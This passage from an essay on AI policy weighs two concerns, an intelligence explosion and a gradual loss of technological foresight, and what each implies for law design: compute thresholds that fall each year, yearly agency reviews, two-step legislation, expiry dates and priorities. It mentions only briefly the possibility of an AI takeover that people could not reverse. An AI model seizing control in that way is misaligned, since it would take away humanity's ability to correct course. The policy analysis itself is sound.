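The two views lead to different ways of writing a law. Suppose a government starts work in 2027 on a law that requires outside safety tests for powerful AI models. The law takes effect in 2030 and is meant to work until 2040. It covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because compute is easier to measure than ability.

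MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third every year. If a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and takes effect three years after it is drafted, a company could by then match a model at the limit with about one twenty-seventh of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model. If the trend is reliable, the drafters can keep the law effective despite fast progress by cutting the limit to a third of its previous level each year.

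If foresight is poor, the drafters don't know how fast the compute needed for the same ability will fall. The table shows how far it would fall at three different rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | By January 2030 | By January 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 8,192-fold |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 1.6-million-fold |
| 5-fold | 125-fold | 1.2-billion-fold |

A schedule that assumes a threefold fall would be wrong by a factor of less than 5 in 2030, which is tolerable, but by a factor of up to about 770 in 2040, which would make the law's limit useless. If an agency instead reset the limit every January using the latest data, the error would never exceed a factor of about 1.7, because the agency would need to forecast only one year ahead instead of thirteen.

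An intelligence explosion could outpace even yearly reviews. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient after 3.7 years, about eight months after the law takes effect. Efficiency rises more than 20-fold during the following year, so a limit that was right at one review would be far too high by the next. In the fastest example, with λ − β = 0.4, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient after 1.9 years, while the government is still writing the law.

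A government that takes both possibilities seriously could legislate in two steps. A short first act, passed within months, would require companies to report large training runs and their use of AI in research. It would also let an agency order tests or delay the use of a new model. The compute limit and the details of the tests would come later, in regulations that the agency could change within weeks.

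The two views also favour different expiry dates for laws. If the main problem is that rules go out of date, a law should lapse after a few years unless legislators renew it. But if the law lapsed during an intelligence explosion, the agency would lose its powers when it most needed them. The government could avoid this by letting each compute limit expire while keeping the agency's powers in force.

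Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect in ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. A company that can tighten its rules this quickly can also loosen them, and so could a government agency under pressure from industry. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but through a clear administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process takes time, so the agency might need the power to impose a short delay first and justify it afterwards.

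### Is the slower problem more pressing?

One could reasonably argue that a gradual loss of foresight is more pressing than an intelligence explosion, though none of these authors does. People already have to write laws, choose careers and build power stations without knowing what technology will do. Better planning for uncertainty would help them this year, whatever the value of r.

| Test | Intelligence explosion | Loss of foresight |
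|---|---|---|
| Probability | Disputed, and dependent on several uncertain conditions | Foresight is certainly limited, but nobody has shown that it is shrinking |
| Size of harm | Possibly permanent and worldwide | Usually smaller and spread over many decisions |
| Warning time | Perhaps months, and developers may notice late | Gradual, but forecasting records take years to reveal it |
| Useful now | Security, outside evaluators, powers to slow development | Frequent reviews, reversible decisions, resilience |

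The claim that the slower problem is more certain needs qualifying, because existing forecasting records don't establish that foresight is eroding. It is certain only that people often cannot predict technology ten years ahead, which has long been true. That is enough to justify reviewing laws more often, but it doesn't show that unpredictability will soon outweigh other dangers.

The more distant problem may still be the one to work on first. Suppose preparing for an explosion takes five years, and the chance that one begins is 4 percent each year. If a government starts now, the chance that an explosion begins before it is ready is about 18 percent. If it spends three years on other problems first, the chance rises to about 28 percent. Putting off a review of outdated laws for three years also does harm, but the government can usually correct the laws later.

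Some losses from poor foresight are permanent too. A country might build the wrong power stations, or let one company become so central to its government that the government cannot replace it. A long series of such mistakes could do great harm without an intelligence explosion. But after most of them, people could still notice the damage and change course, which they might be unable to do after an AI takeover.

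Poor foresight would also make preparation for an explosion less effective. In the example at the start of this section, a budget reduced the explosion's harm by 5 percent, or 1 unit. If better forecasts helped officials choose the right precautions and raised the reduction to 8 percent, the same budget would prevent 1.6 units. Forecasts a few months ahead may be enough for decisions such as whether to delay the next AI model. AI forecasters could help provide such forecasts, although their record on sudden advances in AI is poor.

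The remedies conflict when decisions are hard to reverse. Someone worried about poor foresight will want to wait, try things on a small scale and correct mistakes, while someone worried about an explosion will want to commit early because there may be no time for corrections. An agreement to share power after an explosion is a good candidate for early commitment because people can make it without knowing when the explosion will come or which company will lead. Detailed property law for space is a poor candidate because lawmakers would have to guess what people or machines will do there.

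It makes sense for most public bodies to start with faster reviews, better records and backup systems, which are useful under either view. A city council, for example, can make its hospitals more resilient, but it cannot secure the next leading AI model or negotiate a slowdown with China. The few governments and companies that can affect the pace of AI development have a stronger reason to prepare directly for an intelligence explosion.
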